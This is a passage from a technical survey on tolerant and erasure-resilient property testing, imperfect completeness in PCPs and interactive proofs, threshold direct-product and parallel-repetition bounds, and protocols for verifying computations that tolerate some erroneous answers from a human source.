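A stronger bound needs a property whose testers must read a constant fraction of the string, and proofs so short that the copies need not lengthen the string much. Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues found such a property in *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications* (2019). Their standard tester still reads a constant number of bits, but every tolerant tester must read almost n bits. The lower bound is n divided by a power of log log n, or of log log log n, and so on for any fixed number of logarithms. For a string of a trillion bits, the base-2 logarithm is about 40, its logarithm is about 5.3, and the next is about 2.4.

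They start with polynomials of degree up to half the size of the field. A random one is indistinguishable from a random function until someone has read half its values, so a tester for such polynomials must read about half the table of values. However, the values are field elements instead of bits, and the best known proofs for this property are longer than the table by a power of log n.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues solve both problems by hiding each value of the polynomial in a longer string of bits. For the smallest pieces, they mix k bits of data with 2k random bits and encode the result in 4k bits. Any set of fewer than a tenth of these bits is uniformly random, whatever the data, so a tester that reads too little of a piece gets no information about its value. But a verifier with a suitable proof can confirm the value after a constant number of reads.

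The longer encoding also keeps the proof about the polynomial from dominating the total length. That proof is longer than the list of the polynomial's plain values by a factor that is a power of log n, but so is the encoded list. The proofs about individual pieces still add length, but each piece is exponentially smaller than the whole, so they add only a factor that is a power of log log n. Applying the same construction to the pieces reduces this factor to a power of log log log n. Each round also weakens the theorem, lowering the upper threshold it covers by a factor of about 4 and the guaranteed number of reads by a factor of 10.

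These bounds describe very long strings. After one round, the attached proof is below 1% of the string only if log n is at least 99, which means the string is more than 10²⁹ bits long. The inverse-table example shows the same weakness at ordinary sizes, though the number of reads increases much less.

Fischer and Fortnow asked whether every property of bit strings with a constant-query standard tester also has a tolerant tester that reads less than a constant fraction of the string. The later bound is always slightly below a constant fraction, so it does not quite rule this out.

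### What the separation theorems rule out

The separation theorems show that no general method can turn a standard tester into a tolerant one with a similar number of reads. The conversion that works in the dense graph model therefore has no counterpart for strings.

The theorems count reads, not computing time. Their proofs show that valid strings and strings far from valid look alike at any small set of positions, so unlimited computing power would not help. The bounds therefore do not depend on any unproved assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time.

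A designer who is free to choose the encoding can avoid needing so many queries. The hard examples depend on a proof that takes up almost none of the string, but the designer can give the proof a fixed share of the string, as Guruswami and Rudra did for their tolerant codes.

The hard examples also put all the mistakes in the worst place. If an honest prover's errors fall at random on 1% of the bits, only about 1% of the attached proof is wrong. If a proximity verifier reads 20 bits per check, at most about 20% of its checks would then fail on average. If strings far from valid fail half their checks, counting failures separates the two cases. Anyone relying on this needs a reason to believe that honest mistakes are scattered.

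### Functions of few variables

Tolerant testing can also require many queries for properties that weren't designed to make it hard. Suppose a prover claims that a rule for approving loans uses at most k of the yes-or-no answers on an application form. Such a rule is a k-junta, meaning a function that depends on at most k of its inputs. The object being tested is the table of the rule's decisions on every possible form, and the verifier can look up any entry.

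Tal and Yuan (2026) report in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* that Blais found a standard tester that needs on the order of k log k reads for a fixed distance, however many questions the form has. But the tester may reject a rule that uses k answers in nearly every case and makes a few exceptions.

Chen, De and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas*, proved that a non-adaptive tester, which chooses all its reads in advance, needs at least 2^(c√k) reads, for some constant c, to separate distances of 10% and 20%. They randomly divide the variables into control variables and action variables. Each setting of the control variables selects its own small function of the action variables. They build two families of functions this way, and the control variables alone nearly determine the output in only one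 of them. To tell the families apart, the tester needs two inputs that agree on every control variable but differ in many action variables.

The verifier doesn't know which variables are control variables. If two inputs must differ in about √k places, and half of all variables are control variables, the verifier's choice of places avoids them all with probability only about 2^(−√k). For k = 10,000, that is about one pair in 10³⁰. Even if the verifier compares every read with every other, it needs around 10¹⁵ reads, whereas k log k is about 130,000. (Both figures ignore constant factors.) Nadimpalli and Patel, in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024), showed that the exponential bound is essentially tight.

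An adaptive tester, which chooses each read based on earlier answers, can do better. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2025) gives one that needs about 2^(k^(1/3)) reads, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For large k, every non-adaptive tester needs more reads than this.

Nobody knows how much further adaptive testers can reduce the number of reads. According to Tal and Yuan, even for thresholds of 1% and 49%, nobody has found a substantially faster adaptive tester or proved that a polynomial number of reads is too few. They prove that k^(c log k) reads are necessary, for some constant c, but only for some thresholds just below 50%, such as 1/2 − 1/k and 1/2 − 1/(2k²). A function that far from every junta agrees with its nearest one on barely more than half of inputs, so the bound has little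 bearing on an honest prover with a 1% error rate. A practical verifier can be adaptive, and it remains unproved that tolerance requires such a verifier to make exponentially many reads.

Tal and Yuan also describe a quantum tester by Bao and colleagues that needs about k log k queries when e2 is more than four times e1, though its running time is exponential in k. *Exponential Quantum Advantage in Testing Fourier Dimensionality* (2026) shows that tolerant testing is no harder than standard testing for linear juntas, a closely related class of functions. A linear junta depends on at most k sums, modulo 2, of its input bits.

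### Monotone functions

A Boolean function is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. For example, a loan rule is monotone if an extra qualification never turns an approval into a refusal. For a function with d inputs, a non-adaptive standard tester by Khot, Minzer and Safra needs about √d/e² reads, up to logarithmic factors.

Adaptivity hardly helps here. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that every adaptive tester needs at least on the order of d^(1/2 − c) reads, for any constant c above zero. The proof requires smaller distances as c shrinks. *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity* (2025) removed this limitation by proving almost the same bound at a single fixed distance.

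For tolerant testing, Chen, De and colleagues proved a far larger lower bound, again only for non-adaptive testers. If the gap between the thresholds is constant, the tester needs at least 2^(c·d^(1/4)) reads for some constant c > 0. With a hundred million inputs, √d is 10,000, while 2^(d^(1/4)) is 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰. This is still a negligible part of the table, which has 2^(100,000,000) entries. The best tolerant testers known use learning algorithms and need about 2^(√d) reads, so the number of reads that non-adaptive testers need lies between these two bounds.

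A verifier can avoid exponentially many reads by setting its thresholds far apart. Chen, De and colleagues describe a tester by Pallavoor and colleagues that needs only a polynomial number of reads when e2 exceeds e1 by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs, this factor is 100, so if the upper threshold is 5%, the honest prover's error rate must be below 0.05%. An honest error rate of 1% would require an upper threshold of 100%, which would make the tester useless.

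### Sparse graphs

The number of reads needed to test whether a graph is free of triangles can depend heavily on the ratio of the thresholds. If every vertex has at most a fixed number of neighbours, a standard tester needs on the order of 1/e reads. When e2 is more than three times e1, *Tolerant Testers for Subgraph-Freeness* gives a tolerant tester whose number of reads doesn't depend on the size of the graph. It also notes that, by a result of Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan, the number of reads must grow in proportion to the number of vertices when the thresholds are too close together, so the verifier has to read a constant fraction of the graph.

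Bipartiteness is also harder to test tolerantly in sparse graphs than in dense ones. The standard tester takes random walks from a starting vertex and rejects if two of them reach the same vertex, one after an even number of steps and the other after an odd number. Such a pair proves that the graph contains an odd cycle, which no bipartite graph has. If the graph is far from bipartite, about √n walks are likely to include such a pair. But one wrong edge can create an odd cycle, so a tolerant tester cannot reject at the first one it finds.

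*Tolerant Testing for Bipartiteness and Unique Games* (Yoshida, 2026) instead estimates how often walks that end at the same vertex give it different colours. In sparse graphs this still takes about √n reads, up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed upper threshold below 10%. However, longer walks cross more wrong edges, and the guarantee requires the lower threshold to shrink in proportion to 1/log n. For a graph with a million vertices and an upper threshold of 5%, Yoshida's formula allows at most about one wrong edge in 90,000, even if an unspecified constant in it is as large as 1.

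Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Yoshida shows that for any fixed pair of thresholds below 10%, a tolerant tester needs at least on the order of n^(1/2 + δ) reads for some positive δ, even if every vertex has few neighbours.

Goldreich and Wigderson transferred the Fischer–Fortnow separation to sparse graphs in *Robustly Self-Ordered Graphs* (2021). They represent strings by graphs in which a tester can work out each vertex's place in the string from its surroundings. Standard testing of their property needs a number of reads that is a power of log n divided by e, while tolerant testing needs a power of n, even when only one edge in √n may be wrong.

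### Blanks instead of errors

If an honest prover leaves doubtful entries blank, the verifier needs an erasure-resilient tester, which must handle objects with up to a fraction α of their entries blank. The tester can detect a blank only by reading that entry. It must usually accept if some way of filling the blanks makes the object valid, and usually reject if every way of filling them leaves the object far from valid.

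Blanks do less harm than errors when the verifier can get the same information elsewhere. Local correction of a Hadamard table can fail when a quarter of the entries are wrong. If a quarter are blank instead and the rest are correct, at least half of the pairs the verifier might read are complete, and every complete pair gives the right value. The verifier discards incomplete pairs and needs at most two attempts on average. The method works as long as less than half the table is blank. If half is blank, the prover could have blanked one entry in every pair that yields a particular value.

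Sorted lists also become easier to test, because a verifier that finds the middle entry blank can use a nearby entry for the comparison instead. Dixit and colleagues extended monotonicity testing with blanks to d-dimensional grids with n positions along each dimension. According to *Testing forbidden order-pattern properties on hypergrids* (2025), their testers make on the order of d log n/(e(1 − α)) reads, which is optimal, but work only if the blank fraction is at most on the order of e/d. With ten dimensions and e at 5%, that limit is on the order of 0.5%.

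Blanks are no easier to handle than errors when they remove the only evidence that made it possible to test with few queries. If the prover in the first example leaves the whole inverse table g blank, the verifier can detect that g is missing, but it must still determine whether f repeats a value. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues use the same idea to extend their near-linear bound to erasure-resilient testing, by leaving the attached proof blank instead of filling it with zeros. The rest of their argument hardly changes.

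Some properties take far fewer queries to test when parts of the input are erased than when parts are wrong. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues cite a proof of this by Raskhodnikova, Ron-Zewi and Varma, which separates erasure-resilient testing from tolerant testing. The known gap is a power of n, and the methods behind the near-linear bounds do not immediately give a larger one.

All these results assume that the blanks are in place before the test begins. A prover that answers queries as they arrive can withhold only the entry that would expose it. In the linearity test, for example, it could answer at x and y and then decline to answer at x + y. Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma introduced a model of this in which an adversary erases a limited number of entries after each query.

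The verifier can respond by having more possible next queries than the prover can block. After reading 100 random positions of a Hadamard table, it can choose its next query from their 4,950 pairwise sums. A prover that may withhold ten entries per query has blocked at most 1,000 by then, so the verifier still gets an answer most of the time. *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes with an Online Adversary* (2026) gives testers for Reed–Muller codes that withstand such erasures, also by relying on a set that is large compared with the number of queries. The limit on withheld entries is essential because a prover that could withhold any number of them could always avoid answering the query that matters.

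## Imperfect completeness in PCPs and repeated challenges

A tolerant test allows for mistakes in a fixed object. Verifiers also reject true claims for other reasons, such as unlucky random bits or evidence that cannot be perfect. Many verifiers question the prover in rounds instead of sampling a table.

### Removing the verifier's bad luck

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited power, then accepts or rejects. The standard definition lets the verifier make rare errors on both true and false claims. Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989), in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems*, showed that any interactive proof can be converted, with one extra round, into one with perfect completeness, where the verifier makes no errors on true claims.

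The conversion starts from a proof in which the verifier's messages are simply random bits, a form that Goldwasser and Sipser had shown to be fully general. Suppose the verifier sends k random bits in total and errs with probability less than 1/(3k), which repetition and a majority vote can achieve. The new protocol has three steps:

1. The prover sends k strings of k bits each, called shifts.
2. The two parties play k copies of the original game at once. The verifier draws only one set of random bits, and in each copy it adds that copy's shift to them, modulo 2.
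3. The verifier accepts if it would accept in at least one copy.

If k = 20, the error is 1% and the claim is true, the honest prover loses the original game on at most 1% of the possible random strings. With randomly chosen shifts, any given string loses in all 20 copies with probability at most 0.01²⁰. There are about a million strings, so the chance that any of them loses in all 20 is at most about 10⁻³⁴. Some choice of shifts therefore leaves no such string, and a prover that sends those shifts always wins.

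If the claim is false, the shifts don't help the prover much, because it must send them before the verifier draws its bits. The bits in each copy are still uniformly random, so the prover wins any particular copy with probability at most 1%, even if its answers in that copy depend on what happens in the others. By the union bound, the probability that it wins at least one copy is at most 20%.

Nothing similar works for the error on false claims. If a verifier never accepts a false claim, a written record of one accepting conversation proves the claim. Furer and colleagues therefore conclude that interactive proofs with perfect soundness exist only for problems in NP.

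The conversion handles cases where the original verifier's random bits make it reject a true claim however well the prover plays. The theorem assumes that the prover plays optimally. A prover that errs at random may err in every copy, so no choice of shifts guarantees acceptance. The verifier still accepts if errors spoil only some of the copies, because it needs just one success. But an honest prover that has misread the claim may give wrong answers in all of them.

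The converted verifier also has to read k times as many answers, plus the shifts, which a PCP verifier limited to three bits cannot do. For some three-bit checks, perfect completeness would make the prover unnecessary.

### Linear equations with a few errors

Gaussian elimination solves systems of linear equations by adding equations together to remove variables. If some assignment satisfies every equation in a system modulo 2, it finds one quickly. One wrong equation can defeat it, as in this system:

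- a + b + c = 0
- a + d + e = 0
- b + d + f = 0
- c + e + f = 1

Each variable occurs twice, so adding all four equations gives 0 = 1. Elimination therefore proves that the equations conflict, but it doesn't show which one is wrong, because any three can hold together. In a system of a million equations with 1% wrong, there are far too many sets of equations to try removing each in turn.

Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that every efficient algorithm has this difficulty unless P = NP. For any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the equations from systems in which no assignment satisfies more than 1/2 + ε, even if every equation has exactly three variables. Random values satisfy half the equations on average, so even when 99% of the equations can be satisfied together, no efficient algorithm can guarantee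 doing much better than guessing.

The verifier in Håstad's PCP reads three bits of the proof and decides only by their sum modulo 2, so each possible check is a linear equation in the proof's bits. Such a verifier cannot have perfect completeness unless P = NP. With perfect completeness, all the checks for a true claim could hold at once, and anyone could write them out and solve them by Gaussian elimination, without a prover.

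The small failure rate comes from noise that the verifier adds deliberately. The prover writes its answers in the long code that Fischer and Fortnow also used, with one entry for each yes-or-no function of the message. In the simplest form of the test, the verifier picks two random functions f and g, adds them, and flips each value of the sum with probability ε to get a third function h. It then checks that the entries for f and g add up to the entry for h. If ε is 1%, a correct encoding fails only when the verifier flips the value at the encoded message, which happens 1% of the time.

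Without the noise, a dishonest prover could add many different long codes together and pass every check with a table that encodes no single message. The noise lowers the pass probability for a sum of r long codes to 1/2 + 0.98ʳ/2, which is about 57% for a hundred codes.

A verifier can easily handle this imperfection by repeating the check. With ε at 1%, a true claim with correct evidence fails 1% of the checks, and a false claim fails at least 49%. If the verifier runs 20 checks and accepts when at most four fail, it accepts a false claim less than 1% of the time and almost never rejects correct evidence. If an honest prover gets a random 1% of the proof's bits wrong, the failure rate rises to at most about 4%, and the prover still passes 99.9% of the time.

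### Unique games

In a unique game, each vertex of a graph gets a label from a fixed list, and each edge has a constraint by which the label at either end determines the label at the other. If some labelling satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find. In a connected graph, an algorithm can try each possible label at one vertex and follow the constraints outwards to label the rest.

One example is a cycle of four vertices A, B, C and D, with labels from 0 to 4 and the constraints B = A + 1, C = B + 2, D = C + 1 and A = D + 1, all modulo 5. Setting A = 0 gives B = 1, C = 3 and D = 4, and the last constraint holds because 4 + 1 is 0 modulo 5. The four increments add up to 5, which is also 0 modulo 5, so every other starting label works too.

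Suppose an error changes the second constraint to C = B + 3. Starting from A = 0, we get B = 1, C = 4 and D = 0, and the last constraint then requires A = 1. Every starting label fails because the additions now total 6. The contradiction appears at the last constraint, although the error is in the second. A labelling can satisfy any three of the four constraints, so we cannot tell from the cycle alone which one is wrong.

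In a larger graph, one wrong constraint can cause more violations. Suppose the constraints within each of two groups of vertices are consistent, and 100 more constraints join the groups. One of these 100 is wrong by 1. If the algorithm follows it from the first group to the second, it shifts every label in the second group by 1 and violates the other 99, although another labelling violates only one. If a random 1% of all constraints are wrong, a path of 100 edges has a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

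Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is that, for any ε and δ above zero and a large enough set of labels, it is NP-hard to tell games in which some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which none satisfies more than δ. The number of labels has to grow as δ shrinks, because a random labelling with L labels satisfies one constraint in L on average. For δ = 1%, there must be at least 100 labels.

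On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture. According to Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, the proof gives a polynomial-time method for turning any 3-SAT formula into a unique game. If the formula is satisfiable, some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints; otherwise, no labelling satisfies more than δ of them. Each constraint adds a fixed amount to a label, as in the cycle above, but the labels are bit strings. A formal version in the proof-checking language Lean has 475 files and includes proofs of the PCP theorem and Håstad's theorem on equations.

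The main new ingredient is another code with a noise test. Xie explains that the noise rarely changes what an honest prover's table decodes to, while a large class of dishonest tables is sensitive to it. This lets the proof apply an existing theorem about such tables unchanged. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the ingredient "a completely new bizarre code".

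Aaronson explains that the conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to approximate even slightly better than with semidefinite programming, one of the main tools for such problems. The same release contains direct proofs of hardness for several of these problems. For example, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that approximating the smallest vertex cover within any fixed factor below 2 is NP-hard. Håstad's earlier bound covered only factors below 7/6.

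Imperfection does not make every problem harder in this way. Deciding whether a graph has a perfect 3-colouring, for instance, is already NP-complete.

These theorems are about finding good assignments. A verifier that already has a labelling can check random constraints and count the failures, and 20 checks are enough to distinguish a labelling that violates 1% of the constraints from one that violates half. Finding a good labelling is harder, because no efficient algorithm can do it for every game that has one unless P = NP. If a prover submits a bad labelling, the verifier cannot tell from these theorems whether the prover hid a better one or failed to find one.

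### Requiring most answers instead of all

Some verifiers pose fresh challenges instead of sampling entries from a fixed table. Suppose an honest party passes each challenge with probability 0.95 and a cheating party with probability 0.80. The verifier can require a pass on every challenge or on most of them:

| Passes required | Honest party accepted | Cheating party accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95% | 80% |
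| 21 of 21 | 34% | 0.9% |
| 50 of 50 | 8% | 0.001% |
| 176 of 200 | at least 99.9% | at most 1.1% |

The last row uses a threshold of 88%. If the rounds are independent, Chernoff's bound limits the chance of rejecting the honest party to e^(−200 × D(0.88‖0.95)), or about 0.05%, and the chance of accepting the cheating party to e^(−200 × D(0.88‖0.80)), or about 1.1%. The exact probabilities are about 0.003% and 0.2%.

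When the verifier poses the challenges one at a time, the 1.1% bound holds even if the rounds are not fully independent, as long as the cheating party has at most an 80% chance of passing each new challenge, whatever happened earlier. Raising that chance to exactly 80% in every round could only help the cheating party, and would make the rounds independent. *Distinguishing Distributions Using Chernoff Information* studies how many rounds this kind of repetition needs when completeness is imperfect.

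The honest party needs a similar guarantee in the other direction. If an honest AI system passes 95% of challenges on average because it misunderstands the task in 5% of sessions and fails every challenge in them, no choice of threshold can raise its acceptance rate above 95%.

### Cheating on a batch

Sending all 200 challenges at once is faster, but it lets the cheating party see the whole batch before answering. If that party could answer every challenge correctly in 80% of batches and none in the rest, its average would still be 80% per challenge, but it would pass the threshold 80% of the time.

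A single prover with unlimited computing power gains nothing by coordinating its answers across challenges when each challenge takes just one answer. Whether an answer passes depends only on its own challenge, so the prover does best by treating the challenges separately. A cheating party with limited computing time is harder to analyze, because a bound on its success with single challenges does not immediately give a bound for batches.

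A direct product theorem limits the chance of solving all of several independent problems. *A Probabilistic Inequality with Applications to Threshold Direct-product Theorems* (Unger, 2009) defines a threshold direct product theorem as one that limits the chance of solving significantly more than the expected fraction of them. *Constructive Proofs of Concentration Bounds* connects the two kinds of theorem through a counting argument.

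To apply it here, suppose that for any 80 of the 200 challenges, the cheating party answers all 80 correctly with probability at most 0.8⁸⁰, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. If it answers at least 176 of the 200 correctly, then 80 challenges picked at random are all ones it answered correctly with probability at least 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The probability of 176 or more correct answers is therefore at most (1.8 × 10⁻⁸)/(1.7 × 10⁻⁶), or about 1%. This nearly matches Chernoff's bound without assuming independence.

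### CAPTCHAs and other puzzles

In *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (2008), Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets proved the first threshold theorem for a broad class of challenges. Their main example is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle such as distorted text that people should solve more reliably than programs. Programs solve some of these puzzles, and people fail some. Earlier direct product theorems showed that programs rarely solve every puzzle in a long batch, but people rarely do either.

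Suppose every attacker within some time limit fails a single challenge with probability at least δ. The theorem says that, on a batch of k challenges, an attacker with a smaller time limit makes fewer than (1 − γ)δk mistakes with probability at most

(100/(γδ)) × e^(−γ²δk/40).

The proof turns an attacker that does too well on batches into one that does too well on single challenges. In the running example, suppose an attacker often gets at least 88% of a batch right. To answer one new challenge, a solver hides it at a random position among 199 challenges it made itself, whose answers it knows. It runs the attacker on the batch and checks the attacker's answers to those 199. If few enough are wrong, it uses the attacker's answer to the hidden challenge. Otherwise, it tries again with 199 new challenges of its own.

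In the batches the solver keeps, the attacker gets at most about 12% of the positions wrong, and the hidden challenge is almost equally likely to be in any position. The solver is therefore right about 88% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can exceed 80% on a single challenge within the time limit.

The method requires that whoever makes a challenge can check the response efficiently. A CAPTCHA's author can do this because it knows the original text. The attacker need not be able to check its own answers. The solver may have to run the attacker many times to get a good batch, so the theorem covers only attackers with less time than the original limit.

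The numerical guarantee is weak. In the example, δ is 0.2, and a threshold of 12% mistakes gives γ = 0.4. For 200 challenges the bound exceeds 1,000, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1. Reducing the bound to 1% takes about 14,700 challenges, whereas Chernoff's bound reaches 1% with only about 204 if the answers are independent. Jutla later made the constants nearly optimal.

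No theorem could give a bound much stronger than Chernoff's. Impagliazzo and colleagues consider a case where 80% of puzzles are easy and 20% are impossible. The number of mistakes on a batch then depends only on how many impossible puzzles it contains, and that number varies exactly as in independent trials.

The theorem also covers only protocols with one challenge and one response. Impagliazzo and colleagues cite results by Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor that, against attackers with limited computing time, running many copies of a protocol at once reduces cheating if the protocol has three messages but may not if it has more.

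### Two provers who cannot communicate

A verifier can also question two cooperating provers separately and compare their answers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate during the game. Even with unlimited computing power, these provers can benefit from linking their answers across rounds.

*A Survey of Parallel Repetition and Projection Games* illustrates this with a game by Feige. In one version, the verifier sends each prover an independent random bit. Each prover must name one of the two provers and guess that prover's bit. They win if they name the same prover and both guess its bit correctly. Since one of them must guess a bit it has not seen, they win at most half the time.

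If the verifier plays two such games at once, the provers can win both half the time, as often as they can win one, rather than the quarter of the time we might expect. To do this, both provers name the first prover in game one and the second prover in game two. In both games, the first prover answers with its own bit from game one, and the second with its own bit from game two. The provers win both games if these two bits are equal, which happens half the time, and lose both otherwise.

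Longer repetition does eventually help. *Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Free Projection Games* (Barak, Rao and colleagues, 2009) summarizes the main bounds. If the provers win one game with probability at most 1 − ε, where ε is below 1/2, they win all n repetitions with probability at most (1 − ε³) raised to a power on the order of n/log s, where s is the number of possible answers. For projection games, in which one prover's answer determines the only acceptable answer from the other, the bound improves to (1 − ε²) raised to a power on the order of n. In unique games, each prover's answer determines the other's in this way.

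These bounds cover only the probability of winning every game, so they don't help a verifier that wants to allow honest mistakes. Rao (2010), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, supplied the threshold version. For any fixed margin m between 0 and ε, the chance that the provers win at least a fraction 1 − ε + m of the games is at most

e^(−a × m⁴ × n/c),

where c is the length of the answers in bits and a is an unspecified constant. The bound requires the verifier to draw the question pairs independently and the provers not to communicate, but it does not assume that their answers in different games are independent.

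In the running example, ε is 0.2 and the margin between 80% and 88% is 0.08. Halving this margin multiplies the number of games needed by 16 under Rao's bound, but only roughly quadruples it under Chernoff's bound for independent rounds. Rao's bound also weakens as answers get longer.

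## Single-prover proofs for computations that absorb some errors

A verifier may want to check the result of a long computation that consults an outside source many times. For example, an AI system might need 10,000 human judgements about the clauses of a legal contract to reach a verdict on it. The verifier wants to check that verdict by asking a person only a few dozen of these questions.

### Interactive proofs of proximity

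An interactive proof of proximity is the interactive version of a PCP of proximity. The prover knows the whole input, while the verifier reads only a few positions and questions the prover about the rest. Under the standard definition, which *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) also uses, the verifier must accept inputs that have the property and, whatever the prover does, usually reject inputs far from it.

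Suppose the claim is that 30% of a long list of answers are yes. Because random samples vary, a verifier working alone must read on the order of 1/e² answers to detect that the true share is off by e. With a prover's help, it needs to read only about 1/e. The verifier chooses a large random sample, the prover reports the answers in it, and the verifier checks that about 30% are yes and looks up a few of them itself. If the true share is off by e, the prover must misreport roughly a fraction e of the sample to pass the 30% check, and about 1/e lookups are likely to expose this.

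Rothblum and Rothblum constructed such proofs for every property that a shallow circuit can decide. A circuit is a fixed network of logical gates, and its depth D is the length of the longest path through it. For an input with m entries, the verifier reads about 1/e entries and exchanges about e × m × D bits with the prover, ignoring logarithmic factors. An honest prover that makes no mistakes always passes.

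### Why some computations have no short proof

General-purpose interactive proofs usually rewrite a computation as polynomials and evaluate them at random points of a finite field. This doesn't work when the computation consults a person, who can answer a question about a contract clause but not one about an arbitrary field element.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no other method works for all such computations either. The outside source in the theorem is a random function. The hard example divides a long list of the source's yes-or-no answers into blocks and computes whether each block has an odd or even number of yes answers.

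Suppose a verifier looks up sixty of the 10,000 answers in a single block. If one randomly chosen answer changes, the correct result changes too, so a claim that was true of the old source is false of the new one. A cheating prover can defend the old claim by running the honest prover's program with the old answer substituted in that one place. It then sends exactly what an honest prover would have sent with the old source. The verifier can detect the change only if it looks up the changed answer, which happens at most 0.6% of the time. A verifier that accepts true claims 99% of the time therefore accepts this false one at least 98.4% of the time.

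So for a computation with t questions, the verifier's lookups must grow in proportion to t, even if the prover and verifier exchange more rounds of messages. The theorem also holds if the proof only has to stop provers with limited computing time, because this cheating prover does little more work than an honest one.

### Robust computations

Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid this obstacle in *How to Avoid Debate* by restricting the computation. They call a computation e-robust if, for every input, its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction e of the source's answers are wrong. With 10,000 questions and e at 5%, no set of 500 or fewer wrong answers may change the output.

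Wrong answers must be counted carefully when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the first answer settles whether English or French law governs the contract, and the other 9,999 questions depend on that answer. If it is wrong, an entry-by-entry comparison with the correct run would count almost 10,000 errors, even if the source's answers to the new questions are all recorded correctly.

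The definition therefore sorts the questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels. It then describes how to build a faulty run:

1. Take the true questions and answers of the first level and change some entries.
2. Work out the next level's questions from the changed entries, fill in the source's true answers to them, and change some entries again.
3. Continue to the last level.

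The total number of changes may be at most a fraction e of the number of questions. The wrong choice of law counts as one error, but the output must stay the same despite all the consequences of that error. If French law would reverse the verdict, one error in 10,000 questions is enough to change the output, so the computation is not even 0.01%-robust.

This condition is demanding. The paper's opening example is a contract in which every passage must be correct in a human's judgement. Taken literally, that computation is not robust, because if exactly one passage is wrong, a single false answer changes the verdict. A majority vote is robust only when it isn't close. If 60% of 10,000 answers are yes, 999 of them can be wrong without changing the majority, but if 51% are yes, only 99 can. The margin isn't known in advance, but the verifier can require one. If at least 55% of the recorded answers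 are yes and at most 5% are wrong, then at least half of the true answers are yes.

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest adding robustness through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against scattered mistakes but not against lies that a prover can place where it likes. If five people answer each of 10,000 questions, three false entries out of 50,000 can overturn one question's majority, which is a smaller fraction than the one in 10,000 needed to change an answer without redundancy. For majorities to withstand lies in 5% of the entries, each question that could decide the outcome alone would need about 10% of all the entries, so there could be at most about ten such questions.

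### Committing to the answers

The cheapest protocol for robust computations relies on cryptography and has three steps:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question and answer in a table, and commits to the table.
2. It proves that, given the answers in the table, the computation asks exactly the questions in the table and produces the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks 2/e random positions and the prover opens them. The verifier puts those questions to the source and rejects if any answer differs.

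The prover commits to the table with a hash tree. A hash function condenses data into a short string, and finding two inputs that give the same string is infeasible. The prover hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single string, the root, remains, and sends the root to the verifier. To open one of 10,000 entries later, the prover reveals the entry and 14 intermediate strings, from which the verifier recomputes the root. The prover could open the same position in two different ways only by finding two inputs with the same hash, so the root fixes the table before the verifier chooses its positions. Local correction needs the same kind of commitment when the prover remembers earlier queries.

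Step 2 does not involve the source, because the table supplies the answers. The prover can therefore use Kilian's general protocol, in which it commits to a PCP in the same way and opens only the places that the PCP's verifier reads. The protocol also guarantees that the prover has a complete table matching the root, since someone who could rewind the prover and run it repeatedly could extract the table.

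If the claimed output is wrong, robustness implies that more than a fraction e of the answers in the table are wrong, so the probability that 2/e random openings miss all of them is below 14%. The paper states the overall error as 1/2, which is more than enough to cover the small additional chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. More openings reduce the error. With e at 5%, a false claim passes 40 openings at most about 13% of the time, and 60 openings at most about 5%.

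### Provers with unlimited computing power

A prover with unlimited computing power could break the hash function, so Chen, Kalai and Xi also give protocols that need no cryptography. In the simplest case, no question depends on an earlier answer, so the input and the source determine the true table and the prover cannot influence it.

The two parties run an interactive proof of proximity for the claim that this table leads to the stated output. The proof ends with a list of positions for the verifier to read. The prover sends the entries at those positions, and the verifier checks the answers with the source. An ordinary interactive proof confirms that the questions are the right ones for this input. If the claim is false, every table that would produce the stated output is more than e away from the true one, so the proof of proximity usually fails.

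When questions depend on earlier answers, an ordinary proof can no longer confirm the questions, because computing them involves the source. The prover instead gives one proof of proximity per level, working backwards from the last. For example, it confirms the third level's questions with a proof about the tables of the first two levels. The first level's questions depend only on the input, so an ordinary interactive proof can then confirm them.

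However, a proof of proximity shows only that some table near the true one leads to these questions. There may be many such tables, and the prover could pick whichever fits the entries it has already sent. To prevent this, the prover must send a checksum of each level at the start, and every later proof also confirms these checksums. They come from a Reed–Solomon code, chosen so that no two tables close to the same table have the same checksum, so at most one nearby table matches the checksums sent.

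With 10,000 questions and e at 5%, the paper's suggested length makes each level's checksum more than twice as long as the whole table, so the prover would send less by sending the table itself. The verifier can shorten the checksums by using a smaller e, since a 5%-robust computation is also 0.1%-robust, but it must then ask the source more questions.

### What the protocols cost

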